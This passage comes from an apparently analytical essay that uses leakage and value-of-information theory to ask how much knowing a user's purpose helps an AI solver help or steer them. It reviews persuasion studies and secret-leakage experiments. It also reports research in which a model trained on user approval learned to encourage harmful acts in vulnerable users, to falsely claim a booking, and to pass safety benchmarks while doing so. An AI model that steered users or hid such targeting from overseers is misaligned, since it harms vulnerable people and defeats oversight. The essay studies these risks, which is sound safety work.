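where $\beta$ represents how reliably the person avoids unnecessary costs. Suppose a user asks a materials solver for data on lithium conduction. For a battery maker, getting by without the data might cost two extra steps, so $\Delta = -2$. For a solar-cell maker, the request might be a detour of two steps, so $\Delta = 2$. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of the request are 0.88 and 0.12. If these were the only two purposes and they were equally likely beforehand, the solver would now be 88% sure of a battery.

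These probabilities are entries in a channel table, so an observer can use inverse planning to estimate the table when nobody has written it down. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions about how people plan. Someone who adds pointless steps on purpose, or who is mistaken about what a battery needs, will mislead the observer.

Language models can do the part of this calculation that involves words. In CLIPS, which Zhi-Xuan, Ying, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum described in 2024, a language model estimates how likely a person would be to give a particular instruction under each hypothetical plan. The system combines this estimate with the person's actions, keeps a probability for each goal, and chooses the help with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. It was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, when GPT-4V was given the same situations directly.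 The language models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested had to give a single list of a person's wishes, so their scores can't show whether the missing wishes ranked just below the listed ones.

### One secret, three scores

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, scored guesses about the same secrets in three ways. The secrets leaked from language models. Eight models each had to keep a random number private while answering unrelated requests. A separate decoder program read the answers and gave a probability to every possible value of each digit. The secrets were numbers rather than goals, but the comparison of scores applies to any list of weighted hypotheses.

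The first score, exact match, is $g_{\mathrm{id}}$ applied to the whole number. The second, per-digit accuracy, is a partial-credit score. The third, remaining entropy in bits, is the negative logarithmic score of the decoder's probabilities. For a two-digit number, a decoder with no information about the number would have 6.64 bits remaining.

| Model that held the two-digit secret | Digits right | Bits remaining |
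|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 |

Gemini and Opus both score 100% on exact match and per-digit accuracy, but Opus has almost four times as much remaining entropy. GPT-5.4 leaked more than Sonnet by per-digit accuracy but less by remaining entropy. The Grok 4 figures look almost contradictory, since its remaining entropy of 5.21 bits is not far below the entropy under complete ignorance.

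They are compatible because accuracy depends only on which digit comes first in the decoder's list, while entropy depends on how much probability the true digit gets. For Grok 4, 5.21 bits over two digits corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the true digit. If the other nine digits have about 9% each, the truth still comes first. (Each figure is the best that Fairoze and colleagues obtained on that score, so the accuracy and the entropy for a model may come from different decoders or different requests.)

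The entropy figures therefore reflect the decoder's confidence as much as the leak. A decoder that is right 94.5% of the time should not give its first choice a probability of 16%. By Fano's inequality, with ten possible digits and a 5.5% error rate, an ideal observer of the same answers would have had at most about 0.48 bits of uncertainty per digit, or just under 1 bit for both, rather than 5.21 bits. An overseer who read only the entropy column would badly underestimate how much Grok 4 leaked.

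For longer secrets, comparing exact match with per-digit accuracy also shows whether errors cluster. For four-digit numbers held by Opus, the best per-digit accuracy was 89% and the best exact match was 82%. If errors were independent at that per-digit accuracy, only about 63% of the numbers would have been entirely right. The errors evidently clustered, as one would expect from a decoder that used the digits it had already predicted to predict the next one. A solver that infers a user's goal step by step might likewise get either the whole goal or very little of it.

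A second experiment, with a different kind of secret, found a similar disagreement between scores. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A reader, by default the same model, then either tried to name the word within 20 guesses or chose which of two stories went with a given word. Readers named the word most often for Opus 4.6, at 47% against 27% for Llama 4, but they chose the right story slightly more often for Llama 4, at 79% against 78%. A reader can choose the right story if the word fits it better than the other one, even when the word is too far down the very long list of possible words to be guessed.

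GPT-5.4's reader named the word in 3% of trials and chose the right story 42% of the time, significantly worse than chance. An observer who knew about this tendency could reverse every choice and be right 58% of the time, so the secrecy was not perfect.

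## Which gain functions describe steering what people do?

So far the observer has only had to find something out, but a solver also returns an answer that people act on. *Steering* means choosing an answer for its effect on what people do, not only for its correctness. To model steering, we take the actions to be the answers the solver could return, and the gain to be how well people's resulting behaviour serves some objective. The objective could be a sales target, a training reward or something that nobody intended. As before, using this gain function doesn't assume that the solver pursues the objective.

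### From an answer to a score

Building such a gain function starts with a list of the possible answers. For each answer and each purpose, we then estimate how a person with that purpose would react, and we score the reactions by the objective. If $\rho(b \mid w, x)$ is the probability that a person with purpose $x$ responds to answer $w$ with behaviour $b$, and $u(b)$ is the score of that behaviour, then

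$$g(w,x) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid w,x)\, u(b).$$

Suppose the objective in the running example is that people accept the recommended material without comparing it with others. The solver can give a plain answer, or it can slant the answer to one exact purpose. An answer slanted to batteries might dwell on charging speed and skip the material's weaknesses. An answer slanted to a test aims to please the overseer who wrote the test. A slant that doesn't fit tends to stand out, because an armour maker who reads about charging speed will wonder why. The reactions might look like this:

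| Answer | Person accepts the material | Person complains to the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 0% |
| Slanted, and it fits | 70% | 0% |
| Slanted, and it doesn't fit | 10% | 20% |

Let each acceptance score 1 and each complaint score $-L$. The three expected scores are 0.2, 0.7 and $0.1 - 0.2L$. It is convenient to subtract 0.2 from all of them, which leaves additive leakage unchanged, and to divide by 0.5, which only changes the unit. The plain answer then gains 0, a slant that fits gains 1, and a slant that doesn't fit loses

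$$c = 0.2 + 0.4L.$$

$c$ is 0.2 if complaints have no consequences, and 3 if one complaint harms the objective as much as seven lost acceptances.

### When slanting pays

A solver that gives a purpose the probability $p$ expects to gain $p - c(1-p)$ by slanting its answer to that purpose. This beats the plain answer when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 1/6 for $c = 0.2$ and 3/4 for $c = 3$. Before any request arrives, each purpose has a probability of 1/4, so a solver with $c = 0.2$ slants every answer without knowing the user's purpose, while a solver with $c = 3$ never slants.

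With $c = 0.2$, a blind slant has an expected gain of 1/4 − 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.10. Interface A reveals the purpose a third of the time and otherwise leaves the solver to slant blindly, so its expected gain is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.40. Interface B always leaves two equally likely purposes, so its expected gain is 1/2 − 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.40. In the original units, the share of people who accept the material rises from 25% to 40% under either interface.

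With $c = 3$, the solver's expected gain starts at 0. Interface A raises it to 1/3, because a solver that knows the purpose can slant without risk. Interface B leaves it at 0, because even odds fall short of the 3/4 probability that slanting now requires.

| Cost of a bad fit, $c$ | Belief needed to slant | Before the request | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
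| 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The interfaces tie up to $c = 1/3$, each with an expected gain of $(1-c)/2$. Above that, interface A is more dangerous.

This is mathematically equivalent to the earlier gain function with a "no guess" row. Adding $c$ to every gain and dividing by $1 + c$ makes the plain answer worth $c/(1+c)$, a correct slant worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0. But $c$ now depends on how people react, so overseers can change it. If they take complaints seriously enough to raise $c$ to 1, interface B becomes useless to this solver. The same effort achieves much less under interface A, because when the label reveals the exact purpose, the slant always fits, nobody complains, and the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

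These conclusions also depend on the initial list of answers. Suppose the solver can also slant an answer to a whole field, such as energy, gaining 1/2 if the field is right and losing 3 if it is wrong. Interface B always reveals the field, so adding this type of answer raises the solver's expected gain under B to 1/2, compared with 1/3 under A, and reverses the ranking. A designer who relies on a steering calculation should probably spend more time on the list of answers than on the exact value of $c$.

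### The value of information

Additive leakage is posterior g-vulnerability minus prior g-vulnerability. Decision theorists called the same quantity the *value of information* long before anyone applied it to security. In the 1960s Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn something before acting. His answer was the expected payoff of choosing after learning it, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. The statistician David Blackwell had already compared experiments in the early 1950s by what they let a decision-maker achieve. *Quantitative information flow* also shares some vocabulary with decision theory. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls the observer's actions "choices" and notes that the chance of guessing a secret in one try is one minus the Bayes risk, which is decision theory's term for the smallest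 achievable expected loss.

Knowledge has value in this sense only if it changes the chosen answer, and we can see where the value comes from by splitting it up request by request. Let $w_0$ be the answer that is best before the request. Its expected gain, averaged over all requests, is exactly the prior vulnerability, so

$$\mathcal{L}^{+}_g(\pi, C) = \sum_y p(y) \left[ \max_w \sum_x p(x \mid y)\, g(w,x) - \sum_x p(x \mid y)\, g(w_0,x) \right].$$

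The bracket is zero for every request after which $w_0$ is still best. Otherwise it is the improvement from switching.

Take $c = 0.2$ again. All four slants are equally good before the request, so let $w_0$ be the answer slanted to batteries. Under interface A, a blank or the label "battery" changes nothing. Each of the other three labels has probability 1/12 and replaces a guaranteed loss of 0.2 with a guaranteed gain of 1, so the leakage is 3 × 1/12 × 1.2 = 0.30. Under interface B, the label "energy" changes nothing, since no answer is better than the battery slant. The label "armour" has probability 1/2 and replaces a guaranteed loss of 0.2 with an expected gain of 0.4, so the leakage is again 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.30.

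With $c = 3$, $w_0$ is the plain answer. All four labels of interface A now prompt a switch, for a total of 4 × 1/12 × 1 = 1/3. Neither label of interface B prompts one.

So the leakage under interface A is slightly higher with the high cost than with the low one, although the solver does worse overall. Up to $c = 1/3$, the leakage under both interfaces is $(1+c)/4$, which rises with the cost. Information is worth most to a solver that is nearly indifferent about slanting its answers, because it can change the decision. When the cost of mistakes is near zero, the solver slants its answers anyway, and the request only helps it avoid some bad fits. An overseer concerned with the amount of steering should therefore look at the posterior vulnerability, and use leakage to judge how much of the steering a better interface could prevent.

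Ratios are not useful here. The request multiplies the expected gain by 4 at $c = 0.2$ and by 134 at $c = 0.33$, because the expected gain before the request has shrunk to 0.0025 by then. From $c = 1/3$ onwards, that starting value is zero and the ratio is undefined, although the solver's opportunities don't change abruptly at that point.

### Experiments with and without personal data

A randomized experiment can estimate how much knowledge of a person helps a real language model persuade them. It gives the model personal data in one condition and withholds it in another. The difference in outcomes estimates additive leakage, in the units of the measured outcome. Such experiments were scarce until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

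*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations labelled with those attitudes plus nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model with access to all these data picked the most promising of several draft replies.

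Personal data added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion across the three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, a simple instruction to persuade moved people by 8.34 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence added another 2.3.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that a tailored message did not change people's attitudes significantly more than a generic one. It reports two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position using a single generic message, a single message tailored to what the participant had said at the start of the survey, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to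 find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

This is consistent with the UK result. The American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed an advantage of 0.43 points.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to contradict this. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, arguing a side that the experimenters assigned. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent without them. This figure became well known as evidence for the power of personalization.

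But it changes the persuader and the information at the same time, so it doesn't measure leakage. To find how much the facts helped GPT-4, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported that this difference was significant too, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. They now say that the comparison can't establish on its own that personalization gives GPT-4 an advantage.

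| Experiment | Format | What the model knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,977 people, 19 models | Conversation, 7 turns on average | Initial attitude and reasons, in some versions also nine personal facts | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| 3,681 people, GPT-4 | One written message | Traits and beliefs from a survey | Not significant; the design could detect 2 points |
| 900 people, GPT-4 | Ten-minute debate | Six demographic facts | Odds +48.7% (−2.9% to +127.6%) |

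### Why the debates might still be different

The correction removes most of the disagreement. The debate interval is so wide that it includes no benefit, a small benefit like the one in the UK experiments, and a far larger one. Each type of debate with GPT-4 had only 150 participants. If I had to summarize the three studies in one number, I would choose one much closer to Hackenburg's than to 81%.

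The numbers may still hide a real difference, and the value of information suggests where to look. Personal data can help a persuader only if different people need different arguments. Even then, a persuader that can use every argument at once doesn't need to know which one will work. Salvi and colleagues make a similar point about targeted advertising, which rests on the disputed assumption that groups respond differently to the same message.

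The debates left little room for that, because the prompt told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage. Models have much more room in free conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that current models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that making more claims makes it more likely that a person meets the arguments they are most receptive to. A persuader with only two sentences has to choose which arguments to make, and knowing the person could help it choose well. None of these experiments varied both message length and personal data, so this is a guess.

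Free conversation also weakens the comparison, because a model without a profile can still learn a good deal about what people think from what they write over seven turns. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation. The value of everything the model learned about the person could be larger. Neither value quite fits a solver that receives one terse request and returns one answer.

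Some studies of tailoring have no untailored condition. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot personalized its answers. Lin and colleagues found afterwards that personalization looked like the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalized answers, there was no significant difference between the groups.

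### Newer models

Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with GPT-5.4 and 407 participants. The topic was a flood barrier for an invented city, so nobody had prior opinions about it. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. In some conditions the assistant explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and in some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

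The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Tailoring and warmth each reduced persuasion, and using both brought it back up, but not above the neutral version's level. In every condition, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed that.

An ideal observer would have ignored personal data that didn't help, but the assistant in this experiment couldn't. Its instructions required the tailored assistant to mention the participant's background, and the arguments had to be the same in every condition. The experiment therefore measured the value of using personal data clumsily, which seems to be negative. A solver that could choose arguments to suit the person, without saying so, might do better.

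These differences are small, but steering itself can be strong. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models instructed to persuade with information moved political attitudes by around 13 points. They beat tournament winners, professional canvassers and champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. For each £1 that people could give to a charity, one model raised 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did. In g-leakage terms, the prior vulnerability was already high. Hiding people's purposes from a solver limits only what it gains from knowing them, so a solver that is very persuasive with everyone would remain so even behind a perfect interface.

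These experiments also show that the measured effect depends heavily on when and what we score. When the same researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A gain function for an immediate purchase should therefore use 12.9 points, while one for an election next year should use a figure closer to 1.9.

Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to score if the concern is what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which models tried to change people's attitudes and get them to sign real petitions or donate money. The models succeeded at both, but the size of their effect on attitudes did not correlate with the size of their effect on behaviour. Providing more information drove the change in attitudes, and there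 was no evidence that it drove the change in behaviour. All three 2025 comparisons above measured the value of personal data mainly by attitudes, so we can't learn much from them about its value for steering actions.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures behaviour as well as belief, in nine studies with 10,101 people. It compares people who talked to a model with people who read static information cards. That is a sensible baseline for the total effect of a manipulative model, but isolating the effect of the model's knowledge of the person requires a comparison with the same model without that knowledge.

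### What a bad fit costs

One recent study comes close to measuring $c$, which we needed for the example at the start of this section. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people short social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic. Some addressed the reader's own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and others addressed the opposite profile, such as a post for young, secular, left-wing women shown to an older, religious, right-wing man. The generic, matched and mismatched posts correspond to a plain answer, a slant that fits and a slant that doesn't. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves.

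In the second of their two experiments, with 642 participants, an average personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus, a generic one 11.1% and a mismatched one 11.0%. A good fit therefore gained 2.6 percentage points and a bad fit lost 0.1, so

$$c = \frac{0.1}{2.6} \approx 0.04.$$

Given the loss of 0.1, a fundraiser should slant its appeal to any profile with a probability above about 4%. This estimate is rough because the loss is far too small to distinguish from zero.

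The same participants also rated how persuasive they found each post, and those ratings lead to the opposite conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4.5's generic posts averaged 4.94, its personalized ones 4.93 and its mismatched ones 4.55. A good fit gained nothing and a bad fit lost 0.39, so by this score slanting never pays, however sure the writer is of the reader. The choice between donations and ratings matters more here than any plausible error in the estimates. (In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts had no significant advantage over generic ones on donations either.)

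People who read a mismatched post only had to scroll past it. In the hypothetical materials case, a mismatch could lead to a complaint and an investigation, so the harm might be far greater than any that Caffier and colleagues could observe.

Steering people could also take more effort if they know that a system is adapting to them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which took the side opposite to their own. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four conversations and learned about the sensing only after the second. Participants moved towards the model's position in 53% of the conversations with these data and 26% of those without. The sensing raised ratings of persuasiveness by 1.42 points out of 7 while it was secret,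 but by only 0.33 once participants knew about it.

With so few people, these figures are very uncertain. The disclosure also always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the fall. And the model received the data and the instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone together, so it is hard to say how much the data contributed. In an earlier check, judges compared replies and saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and an instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the data. Without the instruction, the data hardly changed the model's replies, so they could have had little value.

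### Demographics are not purposes

These experiments gave models people's ages, party loyalties, hobbies, initial opinions or heartbeats, but seldom the reason someone was asking. None of them gave a model the kind of information that a solver's interface would try to hide.

Knowing a user's purpose could help a solver steer them much more than knowing their demographic profile. That someone is 45 and votes conservative is only a weak hint about which argument for a flood barrier will appeal to them, whereas knowing that they are designing a battery reveals which properties they will check, which they will take on trust, and what they will do with the answer. A solver could use this to place a weakness where the user won't look. But a user with a definite purpose may also be harder to steer, because they will find out whether the battery works. The persuasion experiments can't show which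 effect is larger, because a political opinion can't be tested the way a battery can.

They also took place on ground where the person could usually see that somebody was arguing with them. A materials solver could steer by what it includes in a list of candidates, without arguing for anything. The design that Caffier and colleagues used would suit this case well. One group of users would get answers from a solver that knows their purpose, another from a solver that doesn't, and a third from a solver with a false purpose. The outcome would be the material that people choose. Such an experiment would estimate both the value of knowing the purpose and the cost of guessing it wrongly. (It should also record whether users were happy with their choice, because the same knowledge can make an answer more useful.)

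Longer contact might matter too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, one had access to earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did, but personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves. What people disclose on one day is part of the channel on the next, so five days of conversations can leak in ways that a single conversation can't.

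### Models that learn whom to target

A developer can also unintentionally build a steering gain function into a model by training it on users' approval. Each reply is an answer $w$, the user reacts with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training favours replies that earn more approval. If some users approve of bad advice and others don't, training rewards the model for telling these users apart.

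*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one setting, users tell a therapy chatbot they are tempted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Most users approve of sound advice, but a few, whose background descriptions suggest they are gullible or depend on the chatbot, approve when it encourages the harmful act. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the two groups differed in other ways, so it did not depend on descriptions that plainly called users gullible.

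Knowledge of the user can lead to serious harm even when the gain from it is small. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns one point more than sound advice from them and one point less from anyone else. If a model can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points relative to sound advice, so training on approval alone teaches it to give sound advice. If it can tell them apart, it gains 0.02 points per conversation by encouraging only the vulnerable ones. The additive leakage is just 0.02, even though the model has gone from harming nobody to harming every vulnerable user it meets.

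Averages in persuasion experiments could hide the same pattern. In the UK experiments, personal data added an average of 0.43 points. Nearly everyone might have moved a little further, or one person in fifty might have moved an extra 21.5 points while the rest moved no further. Nothing in the published results suggests the second possibility, but the mean can't rule it out. Anyone worried about vulnerable users needs the gain for each type of user, $g(w,x)$ for each $x$, as well as the average.

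Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the targeting either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in one where a chatbot tried to book flights with a broken tool, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming it had made the booking and began to talk users out of travelling.

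The users in these experiments were language models following a script, and the researchers chose how the vulnerable ones would react. Real people's approval is less predictable, so the experiments show what training can produce if such users exist, not how often it happens. But products that weren't trained this way already adjust their answers to the user. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that in a study of five models, a condensed user profile in the model's memory did more than anything else to make its personal advice agreeable. The models also echoed people's political views more, but only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

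Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators, whose ratings also train models, are better protected than users. A model generally knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average.

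## Can a solver learn enough to help but too little to manipulate?

The main objection to limiting leakage is that a solver with no idea what people want may be safe but of little use. If a solver knows that a lithium conductor is for a phone, it can favour materials that survive thousands of charges, even if nobody wrote that into the request. An interface that hides people's purposes hides them even from a solver that would only have used them to help.

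### The dispute over human models

Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection themselves in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Even if a system could prove theorems or build things atom by atom without knowing anything about people, they find it unclear how anyone would use it to produce a good future. Someone would first have to translate what people want into exact tasks that don't depend on people, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about.

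They still want more research on such systems, which they think the field has neglected, since most practical safety proposals build in human modelling from the start. Besides their arguments about audits and bugs, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and that an AI that accurately represents people's values gives outsiders something to threaten. They advise designers to decide early whether a system should model people, and then to have it do so either very well or not at all.

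Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the reasoning but not the strategy. In his model, each bit of information about what people want halves the huge range of ways an AI system could behave, and the most useful systems obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want must understand people well, so keeping it ignorant limits its usefulness. Shah thought that safety methods such as containment only appear to avoid human models because their supporters argue that they are safe without showing that they are useful. He also doubted that developers would accept this limit on usefulness unless they coordinated very strongly or one of them was far ahead of the rest.

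Garrabrant and Shah later agreed that human oversight also gives a system information about people. If overseers judge only results, such as whether a proof is valid, their feedback need not reveal much about them. If they also judge how the system reached its results, it will learn something about what they approve of. Shah guessed that this could multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he admitted making up) but would add only about 1% in a marketing system. He considers this the main argument against avoiding human models, since giving up such oversight could make systems much less safe.

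By 2021 Garrabrant's main argument had shifted to what overseers can detect. He thought that with years of work they might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no real hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people is trying to manipulate them. Shah is more optimistic about oversight, but he too would like developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing. He also thinks a science-only system may be the less risky kind while it is only somewhat smarter than people. He fears it more at much higher levels, because a system that wanted resources would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

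### One interface, two aims

Shah's count of bits and Kumar and Garrabrant's mutual information both measure how much a solver knows about people, but not what it could do with that knowledge. With gain functions, we can ask how much a given interface adds to the value of helping people and how much to the value of steering them.

In the running example, suppose the solver can help fully once it knows the field. Energy customers want a material that lasts, armour customers want one that doesn't shatter, and the finer differences don't matter. An overseer who poses as an armour maker wants to see the answer an armour maker would get. The assistance gain function is 1 for the right field and 0 for the wrong one. For steering, we reuse the slanted answers from the previous section, where a slant gains 1 if it fits the exact purpose and loses $c$ otherwise.

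| Aim | Before the request | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Steer, $c = 3$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Steer, $c = 0.2$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the penalty $c$ for a failed slant is 3, interface B is ideal because it doubles the value of help and gives steering no value, while interface A helps less and gives steering a positive value. When the penalty is 0.2, B still helps more than A, but it also raises the value of steering from 0.10 to 0.40. As before, the change comes at $c = 1$, where a slant with even odds of success stops having a positive expected gain.

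So B separates help from harm because help needs coarser knowledge than steering does, and because steering on coarse knowledge is risky. Either condition can fail. For example, if the solver could profitably slant an answer to a whole field, as in one variant of the previous section, steering would need no finer knowledge than help, and B would be enough for both.

The first condition matters less if wrong guesses are penalized lightly for help and heavily for steering. Suppose the solver can help only if it guesses the exact purpose, but loses nothing if it guesses wrong. Consider an interface that names the right purpose three times in four and otherwise names one of the other three at random. The solver then helps 3/4 of the time. With $c = 3$, steering by slanting toward the named purpose has an expected gain of 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0. If the interface is right with probability $m > 3/4$,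 help is worth $m$ and steering is worth $4m - 3$, so each further point of help brings four points of steering.

These figures support a version of each position. Shah's argument is strongest for broad tasks, where almost any fact about people could improve the answer. For a narrow task, the first bit may provide all the help there is, in which case hiding the second doesn't make the answer worse. But B is safe only if we have estimated $c$ correctly and thought of every kind of slanted answer. An interface that reveals nothing about purposes doesn't depend on those estimates, so when the estimates are very uncertain, there is good reason to take Garrabrant's all-or-nothing advice seriously.

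### What it costs to remove information

A designer who starts from a revealing interface can delete words, merge categories or add noise. Each computes a new output from the old one, and Soares and colleagues restate the general result that such post-processing never increases posterior vulnerability, for any prior or gain function. This is because an observer who sees the original output could do the same processing and act on the result, so it can always do at least as well as one who sees only the processed output.

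The result applies to both good and bad aims. Editing a request can't make an ideal solver more helpful or better at steering, but it may reduce steering while leaving help unchanged. For example, we can compute interface B from an interface that always reveals the exact purpose by replacing each purpose with its field. Help stays at 1, while steering falls from 1 to 0 when $c = 3$, or to 0.40 when $c = 0.2$.

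Once a designer has removed everything that help doesn't need, further cuts are likely to hurt. Suppose interface B now gives the right field with probability $q$, from 1/2 to 1, and the wrong field otherwise. Help is worth $q$. With $c = 0.2$, the solver slants its answer to one of the two purposes in the named field, which is right with probability $q/2$, for an expected gain of

$$\tfrac{q}{2} - 0.2\left(1 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right) = 0.6q - 0.2.$$

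Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.75 reduces steering from 0.40 to 0.25 and help from 1 to 0.75. Steering returns to its starting value of 0.10 only at $q = 1/2$, where the label is also useless for help. With $c = 3$, noise only reduces help, because steering was already worth nothing.

Noise may also hide less than it seems to. *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (2008) studies databases that add random errors to counts so that the published numbers reveal little about any one person. In one example, the reader already knows that either nobody or everybody in the database has some trait. If there are nine people and each extra step of error is half as likely as the one before, a reader who takes the published number at face value is wrong two times in three, while one who rounds it to 0 or 9, whichever is nearer, is wrong only about 2% of the time. Similarly, a solver that already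 knows a lot about its users could recover information that the noise would hide from one that doesn't.

*Differential Privacy* (2011) also combines a limit on leakage with a gain function for usefulness, and shows how to optimize usefulness within that limit in some cases. Published statistics suit this approach because readers usually want a fact about the group, while the harm comes from learning about an individual. The facts a materials solver could learn don't divide so naturally, so its designer has to find out which ones it needs in order to help.

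### Systems that are meant to infer goals

Assistance games start from the opposite design principle. A person and an AI system share one objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the system must infer it to help. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks, and after each of the person's moves the robot updates its probabilities for the possible target shapes. As in inverse planning, the system learns the goal from how the person acts, and someone who wants help has a reason to act in ways that reveal it.

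*AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains an assistant to help build structures in Minecraft, notes that solving an assistance game also requires a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions. The steering gain function likewise needed the probability of each reaction to each answer. This lends some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A system that already predicts people's reactions could begin to steer them after a change only to how it scores those reactions.

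Even so, an assistant doesn't need to learn everything it can. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, REVOIR, that asks a question only when the expected improvement in its help outweighs the burden of asking. That expected improvement is additive leakage for an assistance gain function. The paper rejects the common approach of asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most, because that question may be irrelevant to the task.

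On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Another language model simulated the users, and it may answer more clearly than people do. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can help well while asking far fewer questions than its uncertainty would justify.

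The running example shows why the choice of questions matters for safety. Suppose a solver that has seen nothing may ask whether the field is energy or armour, and then which of the two purposes in that field is correct. Each answer provides one bit. The first answer raises the value of helping by 1/2 and, with $c = 3$, leaves the value of steering at 0. The second adds nothing to the value of helping but raises the value of steering from 0 to 1. An assistant that asks questions only to help would stop after the first, so overseers could treat the second as a warning sign. However, they would need to be confident about what help requires, because a real customer might benefit from the second question in ways the gain function omits.

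### How much help do models lose?

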